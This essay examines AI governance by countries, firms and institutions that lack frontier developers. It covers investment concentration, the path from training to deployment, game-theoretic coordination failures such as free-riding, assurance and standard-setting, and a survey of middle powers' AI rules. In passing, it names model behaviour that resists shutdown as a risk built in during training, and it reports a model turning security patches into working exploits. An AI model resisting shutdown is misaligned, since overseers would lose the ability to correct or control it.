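# Coordination failures in AI governance among states, firms and institutions that do not build frontier AI

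## Governing AI from outside the companies and countries that build it

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, tests and agreements that societies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most writing on it concerns the handful of companies that build the technology, nearly all of them in the United States or China, and the two governments that can regulate those companies directly. But a ministry in Brasília, a bank in Frankfurt and a hospital in Nairobi also have to govern AI, and they rely on models that somebody else trained. Their safeguards tend to be weak. Some of that weakness comes from a lack of money or skill, some from choices that governments or firms made for good reasons, and some from coordination failure, in which each party acts sensibly given what the others are doing but all end up worse off than they could be together.

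### The companies at the frontier

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and other companies use it as the base for their own products. Frontier developers are the few companies that train such models at or near the highest capability of the day. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades the safety practices of leading AI companies, covered nine in its summer edition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France.

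It is doubtful whether the French company Mistral counts as a frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition in California's Senate Bill 53, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Outside estimates put both Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere below that threshold, so by this test neither France nor Canada hosted a frontier developer at the end of July 2026. Computing effort is only a proxy for capability, and lawmakers have set different thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk", and imposes extra duties, from 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The Californian test is still useful for governance because it reflects the fact that France can regulate Mistral but gains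 no control over the training of the most capable models by doing so.

Cost explains much of the concentration. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. American companies received $285.9 billion of that, or 83 percent, while companies in all of Europe received $20.9 billion.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 (US$ billion) | Total, 2013–2025 (US$ billion) |
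|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 757.3 |
| China | 12.4 | 131.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 34.1 |
| France | 4.4 | 15.6 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 19.6 |
| India | 4.1 | 15.4 |
| Germany | 3.9 | 17.2 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Japan | 1.1 | 7.0 |

The 2025 column misleadingly makes China's investment look only about twice the United Kingdom's. The figures cover private financing such as venture capital and leave out Chinese government guidance funds, which are state-initiated investment funds meant to earn a return and serve official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that those funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Because that sum is spread over 24 years, it can't simply be added to a one-year total. The size of the correction for 2025 is therefore unknown, but it would raise China's figure.

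The same figures also leave out what rich companies spend from their own revenue, and including it would raise the United States' share. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI. Public money adds little to the rest of the world's total. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in AI contracts from European governments between 2013 and 2024.

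Computing power is concentrated in the countries that invest most in AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes for itself. All other countries together have less than a fifth. Model development is similarly concentrated. Stanford HAI reports that, of the AI models released in 2025 that Epoch AI judged notable, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada.

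### Three kinds of outsider

Leicht counts 193 countries without frontier AI in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay on their prospects. They have little else in common, and it helps to separate those with some bargaining power from those with almost none.

An AI middle power is a state that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market size, regional influence or supply-chain position to affect how AI is used. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is, and much of the AI literature reserves the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues rightly drop the wealth requirement. It would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, and would be a poor fit for Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Their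 list also includes Germany, Japan, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

Some middle powers are home to suppliers that frontier developers cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, notes that withholding them could cut any country off from such chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and South Korea is a leading producer of the fast memory that goes into them. So the dependence is mutual, at least in principle. It is much less certain that a government can use a supplier's position to get better terms for itself, since the supplier is usually a private firm that wants to keep its customers.

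Low- and middle-income states face a more basic problem, which is limited computing capacity and internet access. High-income countries host 77 percent of the world's shared commercial data-centre capacity, and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Only 27 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) therefore advises governments to start by adopting existing tools and adapting them to local languages and conditions, and it calls building frontier models unrealistic for most developing countries in the near term. Some of these states, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, are also middle powers, a category based on influence rather than income. Others, such as Malawi, are not. Losing Malawi's market would barely affect a developer, so its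 government has little leverage.

The remaining outsiders are firms and public institutions. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system without having trained the underlying model, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant or a tax office that runs a chatbot. Stanford HAI reports that 88 percent of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, while the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) gives an average of 8 percent for firms in the mostly rich OECD countries in 2024. The World Bank figure includes firms with as few as ten employees, and adoption is much more common among large firms, so the gap probably reflects different populations more than a sudden boom in adoption. Deployers exist inside the frontier countries too. A hospital in Ohio has no more say over how a model is trained than a hospital in Lyon, although the US government might have more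 say than the French government.

### From training to use

An AI product reaches the public through a chain of organisations. A frontier developer gathers data and trains a model on it, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. The developer then tunes the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and decides how to release it. A second company may build a product on the model, adding its own data, interface and filters. A deployer buys the product and uses it on patients, pupils or loan applicants, who may never learn which model the product uses.

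How a developer releases a model determines much of what outsiders can do. Most commonly, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets customers' software send requests to it through an application programming interface (API). Stanford HAI reports that developers released 45 of 95 notable models this way in 2025. The developer can then update the model, refuse a customer or switch the service off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Nobody can withdraw the model from those who have downloaded it, so honest users keep their access, but a dangerous model cannot be recalled.

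Organizations further down the AI supply chain know less about the models they rely on. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of those 95 models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts or dataset sizes of several of their largest systems. A company that builds a product on a model can see how the model answers, but an organization that deploys the product often sees only the product.

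Some properties of an AI product are settled when the underlying model is trained. Schwab and colleagues give the example of whether a model can generate sexual images of children, which depends on its training data and safety tuning. If the ability survives both, it passes into the products other companies build on the model, wherever those products are sold. A government elsewhere can criminalize the images, prosecute the people who produce them, and order apps to filter requests or leave the market, but these measures all come after the model has the ability. An app's filter also doesn't stop someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer. Removing the ability would require changing the training, which is up to a company the government can neither license nor tax.

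Many other properties arise at the far end of the chain. A bank, for example, chooses whether a model can reject loan applications without human review, which records the model receives and whether applicants can appeal. The state where the bank operates can regulate all of these choices. Leicht concludes from this that governments without a frontier developer should concentrate on how organisations deploy AI. Schwab and colleagues reply that duties at one end of the chain cannot simply replace duties at the other. Much of this dispute is about where the worst risks come from. Help with making biological weapons, skill at breaking into computers and behaviour that resists shutdown all look more like the image example than the loan example, because they come with the model and no single application reveals them.

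States, firms and institutions that do not build frontier AI can influence its developers even without direct control. The European Union already places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models as a condition of selling there, and a large enough customer can write demands into a contract.

### Four tasks of governance

Schwab and colleagues divide the work of governing these models into four areas, which cover the period from before a model's release until after something has gone wrong. The first is assessing risk to a whole sector or society, meaning what could go badly wrong if many people used the model. Whether one hospital was wise to buy it is a separate question. The second is testing, which includes measuring what a model can do, for instance by having experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and checking the developer's claims through audits or certification.

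The third task is prohibition, along with the monitoring needed to detect breaches. A ban can take three forms, each enforced differently. A law might forbid models that can produce sexual images of children, which requires someone to test models before release. Of the three forms, only this one extends to how models are trained. A law might instead forbid people to use AI to make such images, which the police would enforce. Or it might outlaw the images however they were made, in which case enforcement relies on reports and liability after the harm.

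The last task is reporting incidents. Schwab and colleagues take their threshold from the OECD, which defines a serious incident as one that involves death or grave injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, or major damage to property, communities or the environment. This threshold excludes near misses, which may provide the most useful warnings.

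An outside state can perform parts of all four tasks. It can do the most about prohibited uses and about incidents within its borders. For risk assessment and testing, it needs knowledge of the model and often the developer's cooperation.

### What makes an outsider vulnerable

Vulnerability here means exposure to a harm combined with weak means to prevent it or recover from it. Two hospitals that rely equally on one foreign model have the same exposure. If one keeps a second system ready and has staff who know how to switch to it, an outage disrupts its work for an afternoon, while the other may have to cancel operations.

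A country can therefore reduce its vulnerability without building a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and cyber security, makes this case, arguing that dependent states need assured access, a fall-back they can run themselves, and enough expertise to evaluate and operate whatever models they can get. Open-weight models are the obvious fall-back. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best of them were about four months behind the closed frontier on average in early 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber capability that October.

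That is more reassuring for some uses than for others. A tax office that uses AI to draft letters can tolerate a four-month lag. Leicht's objection concerns contests such as cyber defence or financial trading, where an AI needs to be good enough to compete with the opponent's, and being half a year behind could mean losing. He also suspects that Chinese companies are growing less willing to publish their weights. Both points seem to me valid limits on the fall-back strategy, but they don't affect most everyday uses of AI.

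Outsiders are commonly vulnerable in four ways. One is loss of access. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend its two most capable models for all users. Another is attack and misuse, which can happen even if the victim's country has no AI. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that an open-weight model from Z.ai could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

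Model faults are harder to notice. If a model underrates women's job applications or misreads a regional language, every product built on it may carry the fault, and a deployer who sees only the product has little chance of tracing the cause. Finally, outsiders may have to live under rules they had no part in setting. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, and none was African.

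## What a coordination failure is and what it is not

A coordination failure is a situation in which no actor can do better by changing course alone, but some other combination of choices would leave every actor better off. Game theorists call any situation that meets the first condition a Nash equilibrium.

Writers on AI often use the term more loosely. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, list coordination failures among the factors that make every risk worse, and describe them as preventing collective action "even when everyone agrees on the problem". But failing to act on an agreed problem isn't always a coordination failure. Ten governments can agree that AI-assisted fraud is growing and still do nothing because they have no investigators, because every joint policy would hurt some of them, or because they have more urgent things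 to pay for, and better coordination wouldn't remove any of these obstacles.

### Three conditions that look similar

A state lacks capacity if it could not do its part even if all the others did theirs. A treaty can oblige a ministry to evaluate AI models, but the ministry still can't do so if nobody there knows how. It needs money, training or borrowed staff.

In a conflict of interest, no joint outcome is better for everyone. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman observed that the actors with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and those with the most interest have the least power (recounted in Dasdan's 2025 *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a game-theoretic paper on working hours and AI). Chesterman called this a tragedy, but much of it is a conflict of interest. A government that hosts frontier developers may prefer light rules even after it has considered the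 harm to importing countries. Agreement among the importers won't change that preference unless they can offer the government something or withhold something from it. If their offer would leave both sides better off, a joint gain exists after all, and the two sides can bargain over how to divide it.

Reasoned neglect means that a state forgoes an AI safeguard because it has better uses for the money and staff. Adopting the safeguard would mean giving up whatever they would otherwise have achieved. If a country's only three good data analysts are running its vaccination programme, moving them to AI testing could do far more damage to vaccination than their salaries suggest. Such a state would turn down the joint effort even if everyone else were sure to take part, so it isn't trapped in a bad equilibrium.

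### Free-riding

Coordination failures are easiest to tell apart with a numerical example. Suppose ten states all use the same foreign AI model, and each can pay to test one part of it for dangerous faults and publish the results. Testing costs a state $3 million a year, and its results are worth $1 million a year to each of the ten states, including the one that paid. If all ten run tests, each receives $10 million in benefits, pays $3 million and gains $7 million. If none does, each gains nothing.

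When *k* of the other states contribute, a state gets *k* if it withholds and *k* + 1 − 3 = *k* − 2 if it contributes. Withholding is better by 2 whatever the others do, so every state withholds and all of them forgo the 7.

This is a many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Contributing is a burden and changes the total only a little, so each member of a large group leaves it to the rest. Thomas Schelling, another economist, used the example of ice hockey players before helmets were compulsory. Playing without a helmet gave each player a slight edge because he could see better, but it left all of them in more danger.

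No one can give states orders the way a hockey league can order its players to wear helmets. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaty design, starts from this point in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000). He argues that because states are free to stay out of a treaty or leave it, the treaty has to be self-enforcing. Its members must want to carry out whatever punishments it threatens.

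That limits what a treaty can achieve. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a later paper by Barrett, a self-enforcing treaty will have the smallest number of members that can gain by contributing together. In the testing example, that number is four, because three contributors would each get back only the 3 they had put in. Each of the four gains 1, while the six outsiders gain 4 each without contributing. If a member left, the other three would have no reason to continue, and the departing state's gain would fall from 1 to 0. Joining would reduce a fifth state's gain from 4 to 2. So the treaty stays at four members, and the ten states together gain 28 out of a possible 70.

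States deal with each other year after year, which ought to help them cooperate. Dasdan works out when states will keep contributing under the threat that everyone stops for good once somebody is caught withholding. In the example, a state that withholds gains 2 at once and risks losing 7 in every later year. If the others always notice, the threat works as long as states value next year's money at least 22 percent as much as this year's. If they notice only one time in ten, the threshold rises to 74 percent.

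Barrett objects that this reasoning rules out renegotiation, which is common in practice. After one state cheats, the other nine could keep cooperating and gain 6 each per year. They would lose that gain if they stopped for good, so they have a strong reason to forgive the cheat, and the cheat knows it. If parties can renegotiate, three or more states may be unable to cooperate fully. Barrett also finds that cooperation is often hardest when the gains are largest, because large gains tend to come with large temptations to cheat. Only harsh penalties could deter that cheating, and harsh penalties are less believable.

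Free-riding can also persist under a treaty that everyone has signed. Negotiators can often get full participation by asking very little of each party, so a long list of signatories is poor evidence that states have overcome free-riding.

### Payments and penalties

Side payments, in which some states pay others to take part, can create a new problem over who pays. When one state tests the model, the other nine gain 9 between them, so they could make testing worth its while by paying it a little over 2. But each of the nine would rather the other eight paid. Barrett sees this pattern in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Payments made the treaty attractive to poor countries, and the hard part became getting rich countries to pay.

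The statistical evidence is more favorable to payments. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* finds that more states ratify treaties that offer assistance, while provisions for monitoring and enforcement make no significant difference. I don't think this contradicts Barrett, because ratification is weak evidence of how much states do afterward. Assistance may also work by helping states that lack capacity, which is a good reason to offer it, but lack of capacity is a different problem from free-riding.

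Penalties can go further and change which outcomes are stable. The Montreal Protocol, for example, banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members. Suppose each state that tests the model imposes a trade penalty that reduces every withholding state's payoff by 0.5. If *k* other states contribute, a state now gets *k* − 0.5*k* if it withholds and *k* − 2 if it contributes. Contributing is better when at least five others contribute. If all nine others do, a state gets 7 by contributing and 4.5 by withholding. If no others contribute, it still does better to withhold. There are now two stable outcomes, one where all ten states contribute and one where none does.

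Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, similarly found that small trade penalties on outsiders could hold together a large climate coalition, while only minimal efforts were stable without penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that Nordhaus assumes outsiders have promised not to retaliate, a promise they have no reason to keep. When Barrett and Dannenberg allow retaliation, the game is more likely to remain a prisoner's dilemma. Penalties may also hurt the states that impose them. Barrett thinks the Montreal ban was believable mainly because members feared that production would otherwise shift to non-members.

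For AI testing, a penalty that is easier to impose is sharing the results only with those who contribute. Olson called such rewards selective incentives. In the example, a state that didn't contribute would then get nothing, and a state would do better to contribute once three others did. But states too poor to contribute would also lose the test results, and they may need them most.

### Assurance

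In an assurance problem, each actor would join a common effort if it were sure that enough others would. Suppose the ten states consider setting up a joint testing institute. Joining costs each state 3. The institute is useful only if at least six join, in which case each member receives 10 and outsiders receive nothing. If all ten join, each gains 7, as in the free-riding game. If nobody joins, each gains nothing, and a state that joins alone loses 3.

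| What one state gains | No others act | 4 others act | 5 others act | 9 others act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding: contribute | −2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Free-riding: withhold | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Assurance: join | −3 | −3 | 7 | 7 |
| Assurance: stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows why the two problems need different remedies even though they offer the same gain. Once nine states have committed, the tenth does best to join them in the assurance game but to withhold in the free-riding game. Assuring each state that the others will commit therefore solves the assurance problem but does not help with free-riding.

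What holds states back in the assurance game is doubt. A state should join if it puts the chance that at least five others will join above 30 percent, since 30 percent of 10 just covers the cost of 3. Ten governments that would all like an institute can therefore each stay out, simply because each is pessimistic about the rest. (If the institute needed all ten, a single absentee would ruin it for everyone, which is a weakest-link problem.)

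A minimum-participation clause removes the danger of joining a treaty too early, because the treaty binds nobody until a set number of states have ratified it. If the number is six, a state that signs loses nothing when too few others follow and gains 7 when enough do. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) notes that almost all international environmental treaties have such a clause. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes these clauses as a response to uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate.

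The same clause is much less effective against free-riding. Suppose the states in the first game agree that their testing treaty will start only when all ten have signed. Under this rule, each state chooses between gaining 7 and gaining nothing. But if one refuses, the other nine can drop the clause, go ahead and still gain 6 each, while the refuser gains 9. The threat to abandon the treaty is believable only if the remaining states would gain nothing by continuing, which brings the number of signatories back down to four. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environment*, similarly find that states with a reason to free-ride may still choose to bind themselves to a minimum number of participants, but only a partial coalition forms.

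Visible commitments also help with assurance. A government that has hired staff and budgeted for three years of fees gives others a reason to expect it to contribute, while a minister's speech gives them very little. Barrett told Inside Climate News, in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute" on climate.

In a laboratory experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much the procedure for committing matters. Players could link a public good to trade, with contributors putting tariffs on non-contributors. In one version, a single player's vote was enough to impose the link on everyone. In the other, the link took effect only if a majority voted for it, with the required majority set at the point where joining became worthwhile. Players attempted the link less often under the majority rule, but it succeeded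 more often, and overall they ended up better off.

All this depends on states knowing the threshold. The Bochum slides report Barrett's finding that when states are unsure where the threshold for a shared catastrophe lies, they are again tempted to free-ride. If nobody knows whether six members are enough or nine are needed, one more member only slightly improves the odds of reaching the threshold, and a state that would share the benefit anyway may leave the work to others. The threshold is a guess for most AI projects, which is a reason to reserve some benefits for members, as the imaginary institute does.

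Still, an assurance problem is much easier to solve than one that requires enforcement. In a presentation on climate agreements, Barrett (2016) says the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, and recommends that negotiators give it coordination tasks.

### Choosing a common standard

Sometimes everyone wants a common rule, but each wants it to be their own. Suppose each of the ten states has its own form for reporting AI incidents. A single form would be worth 10 to every state, because they could pool their records, but a state that adopts another state's form loses 3 by having to change its systems. If all ten adopt one state's form, that state gains 10 and the other nine gain 7 each. If they all keep their own forms, they gain nothing, and a state that switches alone loses 3.

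Once nine states use a form, the tenth would be worse off holding out, so agreement on any of the ten forms would be stable and need no policing. But before they agree, each state has a reason to wait in the hope of winning the extra 3, and together the ten lose 73 for every year they wait.

Schelling's answer was the focal point, a solution that people settle on because it stands out to all of them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People expect each other to think of noon, even though one o'clock would work just as well. States can also agree on a focal point openly, and an existing text that belongs to no single competitor is a natural choice. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident could serve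 as one.

Compensation also works. If the state whose form is chosen pays 0.3 to each of the others, all ten end up with 7.3 whichever form they pick, so they have no reason to disagree about the choice. This payment is easier to arrange than the payments in the free-riding game because it comes from a single identifiable winner and the states can make it a condition of adopting the form.

Barrett and Dannenberg give a real example in MARPOL, the agreement to limit oil pollution from ships, which led the shipping industry to adopt a new technical standard for tankers. As more ports required the standard, tankers without it became less useful, and coastal states had their own reasons to turn such tankers away.

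### Five conditions and a concession

Dasdan proposes a checklist for the worst coordination failures, which the paper calls structural tragedies:

1. Several actors decide independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Every actor would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
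5. Something stands in the way of enforcement, such as the lack of an authority, poor monitoring or promises that nobody can trust.

If the third and fourth conditions both hold, the only equilibrium is for everyone to seek advantage, which leaves everyone worse off than if everyone showed restraint. The free-riding game meets both conditions, but the assurance game does not meet the third.

Dasdan applies the checklist to the race to build transformative AI, in which developers and states choose between slowing down for safety and speeding up. A severity index built from the five conditions gives AI governance a score of 3,981, compared with 1,000 each for climate change, bank runs and nuclear rivalry. These scores are less precise than they look, because the grades behind them are Dasdan's own judgements and each step on the grading scale multiplies the intensity by ten. AI governance scores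 higher than climate change because its grades across the five conditions are three steps higher in total.

In the paper's November 2026 revision, Dasdan now describes the third condition as "argued, not derived" for AI and accepts that AI governance may be an assurance problem. In an assurance problem, each actor would hold back if all the others did, so universal restraint is also stable. Dasdan cites a formal model by Abraham and colleagues in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma only for some payoffs, and an argument by Katzke and Futerman that the race to superintelligence is a problem of trust. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also supports this possibility, because in it a leading state will pause alongside its rival if it expects a catastrophe to be severe enough. Earlier versions of Dasdan's paper claimed that the theorem itself shows such failures will persist.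 Dasdan has withdrawn that claim and now calls their persistence a hypothesis.

The concession is more useful than the index, because the index cannot distinguish free-riding problems from assurance problems. Bank runs score as high as climate change, yet a depositor is willing to leave money in the bank if the others do. Deposit insurance deals with runs by removing the reason to panic, up to the insured limit, without punishing depositors who withdraw.

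An assurance problem may remain even with enforcement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival states that agree to restrain their AI development and inspect each other. Inspections must be frequent enough to deter cheating but not so burdensome that either state stops gaining from the deal. Even when both requirements hold, racing remains a second stable outcome, so each state still needs some confidence that the other will show restraint.

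This analysis may not fully apply to states without a frontier developer, because they have no frontier development to slow down. They choose instead whether to pay for tests, share incident records or keep a law that investors dislike. Each choice has its own payoffs and may be a different game, so I distrust any single answer to whether "AI governance" is a prisoner's dilemma.

The games above ignore differences between states. Dasdan gives an example with two unequal players. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. The first player prefers to cooperate if the second does, but the second always does better by defecting. The first therefore defects to protect itself, and both end up with 1. A penalty of just over 1 on the second player for defecting is enough to make both cooperate. Before designing a treaty for ten states, it is worth finding out whether only one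 or two of them are causing the problem.

### Three questions for a real case

The games suggest three questions to ask about any safeguard that a state has failed to adopt.

1. Could the state do its share if the others did theirs? If not, it lacks capacity.
2. Is there a joint outcome that every state would prefer to the present one, after counting the other uses of its money? If not, the cause is reasoned neglect or a conflict of interest.
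3. If all the others did their part, would this state want to do so too? If not, the problem is free-riding. If so, it is assurance, or a choice of standard when the states disagree about which rule to share.

When a poor state has no AI regulator, the first question is whether it could afford its share of a joint effort, which may be much smaller than the cost of acting alone. Suppose a competent technical office costs 12 a year and no state in the region can spare more than 2. None of them can afford its own office, but ten of them could share one for 1.2 each. If the shared office is worth 3 a year to each state, each is missing a net gain of 1.8, so their lack of capacity is partly a coordination failure.

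The answer to the second question might still change that diagnosis. If spending 1.2 on clinics would do 5 worth of good, the finance minister is right to choose clinics. That is quite plausible where only about a quarter of the population uses the internet. Foreign governments that want a regulator there for their own protection should then expect to pay for it. Offering the state a free place in a shared office is one way to find out. If it accepts, cost was probably the obstacle. If it refuses, either it sees little value in the work or taking part requires something the offer didn't cover, such as the time of its few trained officials.

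If the state passes both tests, the answer to the third question depends on how the office shares its findings. A state that can read them all without paying has a reason to free-ride. If only members can use them, the state mainly needs to know that enough of its neighbours will join.

The second hard case is a rich state that drops a planned AI law to attract investment. It has plenty of lawyers and inspectors, so capacity isn't the issue. It is harder to say whether a better joint outcome exists. If ten similar states compete for the same investment and all drop their laws, each may get roughly the investment it would have had anyway, but without the law's protection. All ten would then prefer that everyone had kept their laws. But a small state might attract so much foreign money that it comes out ahead even after its rivals drop their laws too. A common rule would make that state worse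 off, so its interests conflict with those of the others, who would have to compensate or pressure it to accept the rule. Or the government may have decided that the law would do more harm than good at home.

If the states do share an interest in keeping their laws, the remedy depends on what this state would do if the others kept theirs. If it would still undercut them, it is free-riding, and only a common minimum standard backed by a penalty will help. If it would willingly go back to its law, it has an assurance problem. It could then pass the law now, with a clause that brings it into force once enough other states have passed something similar.

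Ministers' statements are weak evidence here, since "we had no choice" is convenient to say in either case. Whether the government supports a proposed common minimum is better evidence. The three questions also don't cover the possibility that investors never cared much about the law. In that case the government made a mistake, because it could have done better on its own by keeping the law, whatever its neighbours did. The case then fails the first half of the definition, and the remedy is better information about what investors want.

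## Why rules are weak in states without a frontier developer

We need to know which safeguards are missing before we can judge whether their absence reflects poverty, preference or a coordination failure. Policy inventories help little, because they tend to record that a country has an AI law or strategy but not who must do what under it. The August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues is, as far as its authors know, the first attempt to go through the rules of AI middle powers provision by provision.

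### What the survey counted

The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen states. Four are European (the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland), six are in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia), four are in the Americas (Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru), three are in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa) and two are in the Middle East (Israel and the United Arab Emirates). The researchers chose them to cover a spread of regions and to include only languages the team could read. To check that the sample was varied, they scored the states on economic weight, defence, computing resources, diplomacy, governance and participation in international AI talks. The scores run from 3.42 out of 10 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, without large gaps. Because the sample was hand-picked, its percentages describe only these twenty jurisdictions.

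Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. A document counted if it defined general-purpose AI (or a sub-class such as generative AI), or if it contained rules aimed at risks specific to such models. Rules about losing control of an AI system, or about AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, always counted. Unless it was a national strategy, a document also had to direct a specific party to do something, so a list of good practices did not count.

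The researchers counted 382 provisions, each usually one section of a document, across 101 documents. For each provision, they recorded who bears the duty, what legal force it has and which of the four governance tasks it serves: risk assessment, testing, prohibition or incident reporting.

The researchers also recorded absences. They used the same search terms everywhere, and marked an area as a confirmed absence only after completing the search and putting the results to an outside expert. An empty cell for Peru therefore means that they searched and found nothing. They report 205 confirmed absences, but twenty jurisdictions and four areas allow only 80 gaps, so they evidently counted many absences document by document.

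The paper is a draft open for comment, and it leaves out defence and national security, where many rules are unpublished. Anthropic's Claude helped extract 471 of the 587 records, 98 of them from translated text, and a researcher checked every entry against the source. Because the framework draws partly on the EU's AI Act, it favours the EU.

The survey mostly leaves out general law, which is a more important limit when judging whether rules are weak. A lender that discriminates can break equality law whether or not it used AI, and a hospital that harms a patient by trusting a chatbot may be liable for negligence. A government that deliberately relies on such laws will look inactive in this dataset.

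### Many provisions, little law

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. (Schwab and colleagues give fifteen in their conclusion, perhaps because Taiwan has testing provisions in their summary table but none in their text.) Eleven have provisions in all four, but only the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one in each. These figures include bills that no parliament has passed, and everything the survey found in Chile and Nigeria was a proposal.

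Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Ten states have no binding national rules, although EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany.

Binding law seldom applies to the companies that build the models. In their abstract, Schwab and colleagues write that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but their detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law as one. At most two of the twenty jurisdictions have such a duty. Of the 136 provisions on testing, six are binding.

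Prohibitions are more numerous, but most forbid a use of AI (90 of 127) rather than a capability (24) or a harmful result (13). Only one addresses chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none addresses offensive hacking. 56 percent of the bans don't specify any way to detect a breach.

The United Kingdom's rules are weak despite their number. It has 44 provisions across sixteen documents, but only twelve are binding. Those twelve are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

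Counting binding provisions can also understate how much rules influence companies in practice. Japan has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Suppliers who want government contracts also have to pass the checks in Japan's purchasing guideline, whether or not a statute requires them. The survey covers texts, supplemented by a few interviews, so it can't show how common this is. The 22 percent is best read as the share of duties a court could enforce.

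### Money and expertise

Governments spend very little on overseeing AI compared with what companies spend on building it. The UK committed £100 million over two years when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, compares these sums with an industry estimate of $527 billion for the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. At that rate, the companies would spend the British sum in about two hours and the European one in less than a day. The digital industry reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, more than twice the AI Safety Institute's average yearly budget under the 2023 commitment.

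These ratios are less informative than they look, because an AI inspectorate doesn't need a budget comparable to the industry's. Most of the industry's money goes on buildings and chips, while an inspectorate needs specialists, computing time and access to the models. Chatham House more usefully observes that agencies can't hire enough technical staff to match the companies, so they depend on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily.

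If states had weak law mainly because they lacked means, better-equipped states should have more binding provisions. As a rough test, the table compares the number of binding provisions with one component of the survey's country scores, which uses published indices to measure democratic institutions and readiness to govern AI. It includes only the states for which Schwab and colleagues make the number of binding provisions clear.

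| State | Governance score (out of 10) | Binding national provisions of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8.33 | 0 |
| France | 7.85 | 0 |
| South Korea | 7.78 | 8 |
| Germany | 7.68 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 7.18 | 12 |
| South Africa | 6.52 | 0 |
| Switzerland | 5.51 | 0 |
| Chile | 5.32 | 0 |
| Israel | 5.22 | 0 |
| Brazil | 4.84 | 18 |
| India | 4.64 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 4.20 | 0 |
| Kenya | 3.17 | 0 |

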